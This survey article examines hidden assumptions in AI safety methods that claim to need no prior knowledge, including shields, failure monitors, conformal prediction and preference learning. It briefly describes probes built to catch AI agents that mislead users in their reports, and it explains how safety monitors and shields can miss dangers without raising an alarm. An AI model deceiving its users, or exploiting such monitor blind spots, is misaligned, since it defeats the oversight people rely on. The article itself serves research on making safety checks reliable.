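# Hidden assumptions in AI safety methods said to need no prior knowledge

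## What is claimed when a safety method is said to need no prior knowledge?

In AI safety research, a hidden assumption is a condition that a method's safety claim depends on but that the advertised claim leaves out, though it may well appear later in the paper. The subject arises because many safety methods carry labels like "model-free", "unsupervised" or "distribution-free", which describe what a method does without. Such methods are desirable because nobody has a complete description of a busy road or can list every way a robot might drop a cup. But software that gets no description of danger must still separate the dangerous from the harmless on some basis, and the label seldom indicates what it is.

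Some of these methods block the risky actions of a program that learns by trial and error. Others raise an alarm when a running system starts to go wrong. More recent ones look inside language models, the systems behind chatbots, for evidence of what information the model contains or whether it is misleading its user.

### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the learning program, called the *agent*, receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes this with the field's standard mathematical model, the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action. Those probabilities don't depend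 on how the agent reached the present state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

That sum includes safety only if someone writes it into the rewards, and even then the agent may have to hit the wall a few times before learning to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore add a *shield*, a component that removes unsafe actions before the agent can take them.

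A *monitor* only raises an alarm. It typically computes a score at each moment and compares it with a *threshold*. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built one for robot arms that do jobs like folding a towel. Their scores are meant to rise when a run stops looking like the successful runs, and the alarm goes off when the score passes the threshold for that point in the task. Lowering a threshold catches more failures but produces more false alarms.

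A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is deceptive. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to spot misleading reports by AI agents that run errands in apps. Researchers usually grade a probe or monitor by its *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still work poorly as an alarm, because someone has to choose the score above which it flags a report. Suppose that 5 in every 100 honest reports score higher than all the deceptive ones, and the other 95 score lower than all of them. The AUROC is then 0.95, but a threshold that allows only 2 false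 alarms per 100 honest reports would catch no deception.

Researchers fit a method on *training* data, choose its settings on *validation* data, and measure its performance on *test* data that should not have been used in either step. A good deal of hidden knowledge enters when they choose the settings.

### What the labels rule out

| Label | What the method does without | What it may still use |
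|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A description of how the environment responds to actions | Trial runs, and a signal that reports costs or violations |
| Black-box | Access to the system's inner workings | The system's inputs and outputs |
| Unsupervised | Labelled examples in training | Labels for choosing settings, or a guess about how the data are structured |
| Distribution-free | Knowledge of the shape of the probability distribution behind the data | A condition on how old and new data relate |
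| Without failure data | Failed runs in training | Runs that someone has marked as successful |

Taken literally, these labels are mostly accurate, but most of them are also claims that a method needs less prior knowledge than its predecessors did. Xu and colleagues contrast their monitor with detectors that learn from recorded failures. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, contrast their safety filter, which corrects risky commands to a machine, with filters that engineers derive from an explicit model of that machine. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in the abstract of *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, promise fewer accidents "without requiring any prior system knowledge", and they explain in the introduction that most earlier shields needed at least a partial model of the system.

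Conformal prediction is often called "distribution-free". It is a statistical technique that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the true one at least, say, 90% of the time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) write in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that it makes no assumptions about the predictive model and "minimal assumptions" about the data. The remaining assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the data, old and new together, does not change its probability. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) calls the same condition "one very strong assumption". Both descriptions are fair, depending on the comparison. Exchangeability is a weak assumption for a statistician who would otherwise have to assume a bell curve, but a strong one when the data come from a robot whose surroundings change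 from week to week.

Some readers, including specialists, take such claims as absolute. Jessica (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a post on a statistics blog, collects misreadings from medical papers. A commentary in *Nature Medicine* presents conformal prediction as a source of "personalized" uncertainty for each patient, although the basic guarantee is an average over patients. Other papers risk giving the impression that the guarantee can still hold when conditions change, without any trade-off. Jessica replies that there is no "knowledge-free" way around a broken assumption. Jessica also finds the opposite mistake among sceptics, who dismiss every version of the technique because of the limits of the simplest one. These examples are one reader's collection and not a systematic count, so it is unknown how common the misreading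 is.

### Five kinds of assumption

An *abstraction* is a simplified description that groups many real situations into a few states or symbols. A parking app that marks each street "free" or "full" uses one, and it misleads a van driver when the only free space fits a small car. Alshiekh and colleagues state openly that their shield needs a coarse, finite abstraction of how the environment behaves. The abstraction must be conservative, meaning that it allows for everything the real environment might do. If the designers leave something out, the proof applies to an environment slightly different from the real one.

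*Observability* is the condition that whatever makes a situation dangerous shows in the signals the method receives. Carbon monoxide, for example, has no smell, so a person who sniffs the air for it will conclude that the room is safe even when it isn't. The danger must also show early enough to be avoided. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before the edge, when there is nothing abnormal yet for a detector to pick up.

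*Stationarity* is the condition that the process producing the data does not change over time. A commuter who has timed the bus at twenty minutes all spring relies on it, and roadworks would break it. Exchangeability is stricter because it also fails when the order of the data carries information, as when one late bus tends to make the next one late, even if the timetable and the road stay the same all year. An AI system can itself break exchangeability. According to *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, a model that chooses its own next data point shifts the distribution of its data, and the shifts can build up.

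A *labelled failure* is an example that someone has already marked as unsafe or wrong, such as an email a user has reported as spam. People expect such labels in training, but pay less attention to them when researchers use them to tune or calibrate a method, or to pick the best of several. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, studied detectors that flag inputs unlike a network's training data. Developers usually tune these detectors on a hand-picked dataset that stands in for unfamiliar inputs, and on a standard benchmark, picking a different dataset changed the ranking of detectors. Mondal and colleagues instead hide some categories of the training data and treat those as unfamiliar. Their method doesn't need the extra dataset, but it relies on their conjecture that a detector tuned on the hidden categories will find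 the true boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The fifth kind, *regularity*, is the condition that nearby situations behave alike, as when turning a shower tap slightly makes the water slightly warmer. Regularity lets a safe trial count as evidence about nearby trials. One proof in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from safe policies and works outwards in small steps. It needs a guarantee that moving a distance ε from one policy to another raises the quantity it tracks by at most a constant times √ε. The proof fails if safety drops sharply between two neighbouring policies.

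### Where an assumption can sit

Authors can put an assumption in the abstract, where nearly every reader will see it. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a model-free shield and says in its abstract that safety during training depends on the knowledge acquired about the environment so far. Its list of contributions, a page later, describes a method that "assumes no knowledge of the environment's dynamics". The two statements are compatible because the agent starts with no knowledge and its safety depends on what it has learned. Quoting only the second would give the wrong impression, though that would hardly be the authors' fault.

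Assumptions can also appear in a theorem's conditions. Yin and colleagues train their filter without a model of the machine, then offer a certificate that it will keep the machine safe. The safe states are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, Gx ≤ c. If the machine is in state x and receives command u, its next state is Ax + Bu, where the matrices A and B describe how the machine responds. The certificate requires checking that for every safe x, and for every command a controller might request, the filtered command leads to another safe state. This check requires A and B, which are the model that training did without. Yin and colleagues state in their list of contributions that the certificate holds "under linear system dynamics", but their abstract mentions only a formal certificate. One of their three test systems, a cart that balances a pole, is nonlinear in simulation, so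 the certificate as stated does not cover it. The proof also assumes that the filter's solver runs until it converges, while they report that about ten iterations are enough for satisfactory performance.

Assumptions in the experimental set-up are harder to spot because they go unstated. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, re-examined ten methods that look for odd members of a network, such as fraudulent accounts, without using labels in training. They found that developers had often used the true labels to choose the settings. For example, ANEMONE's developers set a mixing weight to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 on three datasets, and a user without labels would have no way to arrive at those numbers. They also found that the gap in AUROC between the best and worst settings, as a share of the best, averaged 7.3%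 for the least sensitive detector and 30.0% for the most sensitive. Some researchers disclose such use of labels. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) states that its "unsupervised" detectors "are not truly unsupervised", because the experimenters had removed known anomalies from the training data and used labels to select settings.

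Later work sometimes finds assumptions that the original paper does not state. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) presents contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies an "implicit assumption" behind this method about which feature stands out in a model's activations.

### Why this matters more for safety

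When an assumption behind a system's ordinary performance fails, someone usually notices. A film recommender that misjudges its users, for example, gets fewer clicks. A failed assumption in a safety monitor is harder to notice, because a monitor that cannot detect a danger raises no alarm, just as a working monitor raises none when all is well. A guarantee on the monitor may not reveal the problem. The one that Xu and colleagues offer limits false alarms, so it would hold even for a monitor that missed every failure.

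A safety filter can make a system less safe without reporting an error, as happened in experiments by Yin and colleagues. For comparison, they ran a conventional filter, built on a linear approximation of the cart and pole, on a task where the cart had to follow a moving target. At the highest noise level, the filter's solver could find no acceptable command and returned an error, which any engineer would see. At the next level down it reported no such error, but the system broke its safety limits in 68.08% of steps, compared with 23.31% without a filter. Yin and colleagues attribute the filter's problems to planning too few steps ahead, and the linear approximation may also have contributed.

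adamShimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, takes the worry further. The engineers of the Apollo moon missions dealt with engines that blew up and metal that warped by testing, fixing and testing again. adamShimi argues that a very powerful AI system might not allow a second try, so researchers have to question their assumptions before they run it, a habit that the essay calls "epistemological vigilance". That argument rests on a view of future systems that not everyone shares, and it has little force for a robot that folds towels, where a failure costs a crumpled towel. A milder version applies much more widely. Serious accidents are rare, so developers may get very few chances to learn from experience that an assumption has stopped holding, and each of those chances is an accident.

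## Could any safety method work without assumptions?

A safety method cannot do anything useful without some assumptions. The simplest proof uses a *counterexample pair*, two situations that look identical to the method but differ in whether its output is safe.

### Two unmarked doors

A hypothetical robot is in a corridor that ends in two unmarked doors. One opens onto a lift shaft, which would destroy the robot, and the other onto the room where it has work to do. In world L the shaft is on the left, in world R it is on the right, and the two worlds are otherwise identical. The robot can open either door or stay where it is, and staying is harmless in both worlds.

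Before the first choice, the robot's sensors give the same readings in both worlds. Whatever its software, even if it chooses at random, it therefore has the same probability of taking each action in both. It chooses the left door with probability a, the right door with probability b and staying put with probability c, where a + b + c = 1. The probability of destruction is a in world L and b in world R. These add up to 1 − c, so the larger is at least (1 − c)/2.

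If the robot has to pick a door, c is 0 and the risk is at least 50% in one of the worlds. A coin toss gives exactly 50% in both. Going left with 90% probability lowers the risk to 10% in world R but raises it to 90% in world L. The risk is zero in both worlds only if a and b are both zero, which means the robot stays in the corridor forever. Trial and error doesn't help, because the robot can only learn which door is dangerous by trying one, and that may destroy it.

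A better guarantee requires a way to rule out one of the two buildings or tell them apart. For example, someone might know that builders never put the shaft on the left, or that a draught comes under the door when there is a shaft behind it. A probability would also help. If the shaft is on the left in nine buildings out of ten, a robot that goes right will fall in only one out of ten. But each of these is a claim about buildings that could be false. Similar arguments show that no distribution-free method can give useful guarantees for every individual kind of case, and that arbitrary features of a text can pass a label-free test for a language model's knowledge.

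Staying in the corridor meets the safety requirement but gets no work done. A guarantee that a useless method can meet is *vacuous*. A limit on false alarms is vacuous on its own, and so is a guarantee to catch every failure, because an alarm that sounds constantly would meet it. Even doing nothing assumes that the corridor is a safe place to wait. That would be false in a fire, and a drone in flight has no such place to wait.

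### The first step of learning

Researchers who work on safe exploration, meaning trial-and-error learning that avoids disasters, tend to be open about needing assumptions. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, write that without some prior safety knowledge, nobody can guarantee that the agent's first steps, or later ones, will be safe. They therefore give their agent an initial set of actions known to be safe. They also give it information about which actions are immediately dangerous, but not about which harmless-looking ones lead to danger later.

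The agent learns about the rest through *analogies*. In the paper's example, a tightrope walker practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The designers tell the agent which situations on the two ropes correspond, and give a number Δ that limits how far the probabilities of corresponding outcomes can differ. If Δ is 0, everything the agent learns on the low rope holds on the high one. If the designers forgot that the high rope is windier, the proof doesn't apply to the real crossing.

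Their definition of success also usually rules out an agent that stays safe by doing nothing. With high probability the agent must never take a dangerous action, and it may spend only a limited number of steps doing noticeably worse than the best safe policy. An agent that does nothing will usually break the second condition. The first condition covers the whole run because small risks at each step add up. At a risk of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one dangerous action in 1,000 steps is about 63%.

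In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the agent starts somewhere safe. A single place where it can safely stay is enough, so the corridor would qualify. They add that a safe start is not enough if safety can change abruptly from one place to the next, which is the problem with the doors. Their method therefore assumes regularity, meaning that safety changes gradually between neighbouring places, as well as a safe start.

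### Mistakes that can be undone

Many standard exploration algorithms would open both doors. They add a bonus to the reward for anything the agent has rarely tried, so it keeps trying new things until little is left to learn. This works well if the agent can recover from opening the wrong door. The formal condition is *ergodicity*, which means the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) paraphrases it as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".

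"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" criticizes researchers for presenting ergodicity, the assumption that any state can eventually be reached from any other, as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in problems of practical interest. A robot helicopter that has crashed, for example, can't get back into the air by itself. Without ergodicity, the guarantee of efficient learning no longer holds, and the machine may break before it has learned much.

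Moldovan and Abbeel propose a weaker requirement. They call a way of exploring safe at level δ if, whenever the agent is told to return, it can get back with probability at least δ. In their example, an agent can travel to a place B in two equally likely worlds, but the way back runs through U in one world and through L in the other. A way back exists in both worlds, but the agent doesn't know which one to take because it can't tell which world it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy whose chance of success, averaged over the possible worlds, is at least δ.

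That average needs a probability for each possible world, and these probabilities are the remaining assumption. If the designers assign the true world a probability of zero, the guarantee does not cover what will happen to the helicopter.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a much more general result about learning from examples, the *no-free-lunch theorem*. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with someone who predicts each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. Any prediction rule gets every day right in one history, one day wrong in three histories, two days wrong in another three, and every day wrong in the last. Averaged over all eight histories, the share of wrong predictions is (0 + 3 × ⅓ + 3 × ⅔ + 1)/8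 = ½, so a rule that expects more of the same does no better on average than one that always expects a change.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. The standard technique of cross-validation, for example, tests several candidates on data held back from training and keeps the best one. According to Wolpert, this has no more formal justification than keeping the worst.

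The conclusion depends on giving every possible history the same weight. Critics pointed out that this amounts to assuming a world in which nobody can learn anything, since even after a thousand tasty breakfasts, the next is as likely to be bad as tasty. Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers a different weighting has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that equal weighting needs justifying too, and that Wolpert hasn't justified it. I find it hard to see what could justify equal weighting.

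A weaker statement holds without any weighting. For every algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this is less damaging than it sounds, because many standard algorithms also use a *model*, a family of candidate rules that the user chooses. One common method picks the rule in the family that makes the fewest errors on the training data. One can prove that, with enough data and a family that isn't too rich, this rule will do nearly as well as the best one in the family, but not that the family contains a good rule. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise concludes that a justification relative to the model is available but an "absolute" one is not.

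The theorem is compatible with some methods working better than others in practice, as Wolpert said from the start. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the patterns that actually occur. The standard version of the theorem also counts every error equally, and its result may not hold under other ways of scoring. A fire alarm, for example, needs a different score because a missed fire is far worse than a false alarm. The theorem alone is therefore no objection to any particular safety method. A critic has to name two situations that the method fails to distinguish and show that both could happen.

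### What does a person want?

The robot in the corridor lacks a fact about the building, but the same problem arises with human preferences even when an observer knows all of a person's behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses people's behaviour to infer the reward they seem to be pursuing, so that a machine can pursue it for them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether this is possible without assumptions about how rational people are. They assumed that the observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation.

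They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy π and accounts for the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. Any R will fit, because p could be a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π.

Suppose that Ana picks tea over coffee every morning. Perhaps tea is worth 1 to her and coffee 0, and she picks the higher value. Or perhaps tea is worth −1 and coffee 0, and she picks the lower. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reversed planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so an anti-rational agent with reward −R behaves exactly like a rational agent with reward R. A robot that accepted the anti-rational explanation would bring Ana coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever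 the robot does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Choosing between tea and coffee by coin toss gives a shortfall of exactly half.

Scientists often use Occam's razor, which means preferring the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair (p, R). Changing (p, R) to (−p, −R) takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs are nearly the same length. A typical simplicity rule halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of program. If the minus signs add three bits, the sensible explanation gets only 8 times the weight of the other, and more observation can't change that ratio because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

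They also argue that the sensible explanation isn't even among the simplest. A planner that follows π by rote, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, is about as short as an explanation can be in any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer, citing the number of human biases and disagreements about what counts as rational.

This conjecture is the weakest part of the paper. An explanation of a human mind can be very long and still be the shortest there is. The argument also seems to prove too much, since a physicist could likewise replace the laws of nature with a rule that lists everything that happens. But the minus-sign result doesn't depend on the conjecture. An odd split between planner and reward is harmless for predicting what Ana will do, but becomes harmful when someone takes the reward out of the pair and gives it to a machine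 to maximise.

One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, thought the arbitrary-rewards result added little to the theorem by Everitt and colleagues and that the simplicity result was the real contribution. Another objected that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity. This second objection has some merit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. It is reasonable to assume that drivers choose sensibly when most of them want to get home.

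Assuming rationality is not enough to determine the reward, however. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when the planner is known, the reward can be identified only up to a bonus attached to each state. For example, paying someone to enter a room and charging them the equivalent when they leave changes none of their decisions. Economists deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in advance, which is a further assumption.

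Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to find out how little one has to assume. They simulated agents with various biases in small grid worlds and trained a neural network to learn the planner and the reward together. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that it is close to optimal. To build in the second assumption, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent. The rewards it then inferred were good enough to earn 86.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 2.6% without this initial training. But the version without it was better at predicting what an optimal agent would do in new grids (72.4% accuracy against 63.6%), so choosing between the two by their predictions would have favored the one that inferred much worse rewards.

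### Which assumption remains?

A safety method can still assume less than earlier methods did. One assumption is strictly weaker than another if it holds in every world where the other holds, and in some others. Replacing the stronger assumption with the weaker one is progress because the guarantee then covers more worlds. For example, every policy meets Moldovan and Abbeel's safety condition in an ergodic world. The condition also makes sense in worlds that aren't ergodic, such as one where a helicopter can crash.

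Often, though, a new method swaps one assumption for another, and neither is strictly weaker.

| Method | What the agent has to find out | What the designers supply |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Which of many possible worlds it is in | A probability for each possible world |
| Turchetta and colleagues | Which places are safe | A safe start, the exact result of every action, and a limit on how fast safety changes |
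| Roderick and colleagues | Where actions lead, including by chance | A safe start, a list of immediate dangers, and analogies between situations |

The assumptions of Turchetta and colleagues better fit a rover with reliable motors on unmapped ground. Those of Roderick and colleagues are closer to the case of a machine that responds unpredictably but whose operators know exactly what counts as an accident. Saying that either method makes fewer assumptions would not help someone choose between them.

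A weaker assumption can also reduce performance. Shah and colleagues tested a method that computed plans exactly and assumed the agent was optimal. It earned 98.1% of the maximum reward when the agent was optimal, but 8.7% when the agent only tended to prefer better actions. Their learned planner, which assumed the agent was close to optimal, earned 88.5% in the first case and 91.3% in the second. The stronger assumption is better for a flawless agent, but the demonstrators that matter here are people, who make mistakes.

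## What do reinforcement learning methods rely on when they are given no model of the system?

They rely on knowledge that people supply in other forms. For each method below, someone has defined what counts as an accident and chosen the signals the safety component receives. For some methods, people have also listed everything that could happen next. Without such a list, the agent must have accidents before the method can prevent them.

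### Shields built from a supplied model

Alshiekh and colleagues did not claim that the shield they proposed in 2017 works without a model. In their running example, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The controller should learn to save energy within these rules.

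The designers write down the rules and an abstraction that describes how the water level can change. A program combines the two into a *safety game* between the controller and an imaginary opponent, who can choose any flows the abstraction allows. The game for the tank has 602 states. The program marks the states in which the controller has broken a rule, then repeatedly marks the states from which the opponent can force the game into a marked one, until it finds no more. The shield blocks every action that could lead to a marked state.

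For example, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 3 × 2 = 6 litres while nothing flows out, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes before it may open again. The program finds these limits without any overflow, but they depend on the stated flows. If the pump could deliver 3 litres per second, 93 litres would no longer be a safe level, since 93 + 9 = 102.

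A wrong abstraction can also disable the shield. The designers only promise safety in environments that fit the abstraction, so when the environment visibly does something the abstraction rules out, the controller counts as having won the game. From then on, the shield treats every action as safe and blocks nothing. Alshiekh and colleagues note that such an event proves the abstraction wrong, so an engineer could at least use it to trigger an alarm. They argue that some approximate model is "unavoidable" whenever the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

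### Learning the abstraction from experience

*Dynamic shielding*, the method that Waga and colleagues advertise as needing no prior system knowledge, builds the abstraction while the agent is learning. Their version of the water tank has flows in whole litres per step, and the method works as follows:

1. A program logs each episode as a sequence of inputs and outputs. The inputs are the valve command and the inflow and outflow that went with it. The output is "low" if the tank is empty, "high" if it is full and "safe" otherwise, together with a signal that shows whether the valve moved too soon.
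2. The program arranges the logs in a tree. Two episodes share a branch until the first step at which they differ.
3. It merges points in the tree whose recorded futures agree, which turns the tree into a finite machine with loops.
4. It combines this machine with the written rules and solves the safety game.
5. The shield blocks the actions that could lose the game, and the program repeats the whole process as new episodes come in.

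Merging histories lets the shield block an action after a history in which the agent has never tried it. Suppose the tank once overflowed when the agent opened the valve after a certain history. If the program has merged that history with another, the shield will block opening the valve after either.

But each merge is a guess, because the standard algorithm merges two points unless doing so is inconsistent with the logs. This leads to many bad merges early in training, when there are few logs. Waga and colleagues therefore also require the two points to share a recorded stretch of future longer than a threshold. The threshold is at most five steps in their experiments, so six shared steps are always enough. In the tank example, that is weak evidence that two points are alike. The shield doesn't receive the water level, and six steps can raise it by at most 12 litres, so tanks at 50 and 80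 litres will both look "safe" throughout. The program could merge the two and predict the same future for both until an overflow shows that the prediction is wrong.

### What dynamic shielding still needs

| Requirement | In the water tank | Where the paper states it |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The tank must not be empty or full, and the valve must not move too soon | Section on specifications |
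| A small set of symbols for what the shield observes | "Low", "safe" and "high" | Description of the benchmarks and an appendix |
| Determinism, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs | The recorded flows fully determine the next level | Background on the learning algorithm, description of the benchmarks, and conclusion |
| Permission to try anything that has not yet gone wrong | The agent may open the valve on an almost full tank until one has overflowed | Section on incomplete models |
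| A learned machine that covers everything the real system can do | The machine must reproduce every possible sequence of flows | Condition of the safety theorem |

The paper states all of these requirements, but none appear in its abstract. If "system knowledge" means knowledge of how the system behaves, a rule against overflowing arguably doesn't count. That is a fair defence of the written rules, but it works less well for the symbols. In a simulated car race, the designers programmed the shield to read from certain pixels whether the road ahead curves left or right. They wanted to prevent spins, in which the car leaves the road and keeps rotating, so they gave the shield a rule against staying off the road for several steps. To choose that rule, someone had to know beforehand that staying off the road tends to lead to a spin.

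Determinism is the hardest requirement for a user to meet, because the owner of a real black-box system can't remove its randomness. To meet the requirement, Waga and colleagues removed all randomness from their benchmarks except what the shield could observe. For the car race, they fixed the random seed so that the course was always the same, and they also made the curves smoother.

Chance events are harmless if they can be observed as soon as they happen, because the program can record them as moves by the environment. In one benchmark, for example, a taxi may break down when it hits a barrier, and the program records this as a move called "Break". A slow leak in the water tank would be a problem, because the same recorded flows would sometimes leave the tank empty and sometimes not, and no deterministic machine can reproduce both outcomes.

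The shield also treats untried actions as safe. Waga and colleagues chose this because a shield that blocked everything unfamiliar would stop the agent from learning. As a result, the tank has to overflow before the shield can prevent later overflows. Any method that starts with no information about where the dangers are must either run into a danger before it can prevent it or do nothing.

Their safety theorem is correct, but it applies only late in training. It guarantees that the agent will break no rule if the learned machine contains every input sequence that the real system allows and gives the right output for each. They argue that training will meet this condition "in the limit", assuming that the agent eventually tries every available action and that episodes are long enough to reach every state. By then the agent has done most of the dangerous exploration that the shield was meant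 to make safer. The theorem also provides no test for whether the machine is complete yet.

### How well dynamic shielding worked

Waga and colleagues compared dynamic shielding with ordinary reinforcement learning and with *safe padding*, an earlier method that keeps the agent at a distance from places it has learned are dangerous. They trained 30 controllers with each method on each of seven benchmarks, 630 in all.

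Dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with accidents on every benchmark, but the benefit varied a lot. In the car race, it reduced the number of these episodes by about 77% compared with ordinary learning. In GridWorld, where a robot must cross a small arena without touching the walls or another robot that moves at random, it reduced the number by about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623.

The finished GridWorld controllers were also worse. They completed 73% of test episodes without an accident, compared with 80% after ordinary learning, and their average reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues think the shield had grouped some useful actions with harmful ones and blocked both. In the taxi benchmark, however, the share of safe test episodes rose from 57% to 100%. Merging relies on the assumption that histories with similar recorded futures will keep behaving alike, which seems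 to have held much better for the taxi than for the robot.

These results support the claim that the method reduces accidents during training. They provide little evidence about how it would do on an unaltered black box, since every benchmark had been made deterministic first.

### Systems that behave randomly

Tappler, Pranger and colleagues dropped the assumption of determinism in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022). Their program also merges points in a tree of histories, but it merges two points when a statistical test finds no significant difference between their futures. The resulting machine includes probabilities, which the shield uses to compare each action with the safest one available. In their experiments, the shield blocks an action if its chance of avoiding an accident over the next two steps is less than 95% of the safest action's chance. If the safest action has a 90%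 chance, the shield blocks any action with a chance below 85.5%.

Tappler and colleagues call their approach "model-free" and therefore suitable for black-box environments, but it assumes that someone supplies a function that extracts the safety-relevant part of each observation. In the experiments, an agent crosses slippery ground with pits, and this function returns the type of terrain and which of the four neighbouring tiles contain a pit. The shield must still learn how likely the agent is to slip, but the function gives it the locations of nearby pits. On a real robot, someone would have to build a pit detector first.

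During training, the program assumes that an action with unknown effects leaves the agent as safe as it was, so the agent can explore. For the shield that stays in place after training, the paper proposes assuming that such actions are unsafe. It also states openly that the agent has to experience some violations to learn from.

The benefit again depended on the environment. Tappler and colleagues tested three layouts in eight sizes, with 30 repetitions of each. The shield made hardly any difference in the layout where good routes stay well away from the pits. In the largest versions of the other two, agents with a shield learned to reach the goal, while those without one still did not reach it consistently after 30,000 episodes. But in one of these two layouts, agents fell into pits in nearly every episode at the start of training, with or without a shield. In its largest version, the number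 of falls still varied widely between shielded runs at the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some learned models had missed information relevant to safety.

More recent work starts with part of the model. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designers know which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is. They consider this much more realistic than knowing the exact probabilities. Because the shield is given the possible transitions, including those that lead to accidents, it can guard against accidents from the first episode.

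An overly cautious shield can prevent the agent from learning that an action is safe enough. Suppose the data so far show only that an action leads to an accident with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the designers accept up to 20%. A cautious shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action. The agent then collects no more data on it, so the estimate may never improve, even if the true probability is 10%. Brorholt and colleagues found that this could close off large parts of the environment. To avoid this, they let the agent ignore the shield and take a random action on 5% of steps, which brings back some of the danger.

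In a simulation of two aircraft on crossing paths, a shield that used worst-case estimates of uncertain probabilities could lead to a less safe final policy than one that used best-case estimates. The agent would find a mediocre route early on, and the shield would keep it there because routes the agent had hardly tried looked less safe.

Brorholt and colleagues also had to choose how many steps ahead the shield should look. In one of their environments, the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, one safe and one that gives a higher reward but may end in an accident. Agents whose shield looked 75 steps ahead or less learned to take the riskier road and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes, while those whose shield looked 100 steps ahead took the safe road and had none. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, looking 200 steps ahead instead of 6 cut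 the accident rate from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24. Choosing a good number requires some idea of how long a danger can take to appear, which is a fact about the system.

### Agents that cannot see everything

All these shields receive signals that someone chose because they show the danger. An agent often can't see everything that matters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) studied six tasks with this limitation. In one, an agent has to reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. The agent sees only the squares around it, but it can use a turn to scan the whole grid.

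The shield keeps a list of every state the world could be in, given everything the agent has done and seen. After each move, it replaces these states with all those that could follow from them, then deletes the ones that conflict with the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent could still stay safe afterwards, whichever state on the list is the true one. For example, if the robot could be in the square to the south, the shield won't let the agent go there, however unlikely a collision is.

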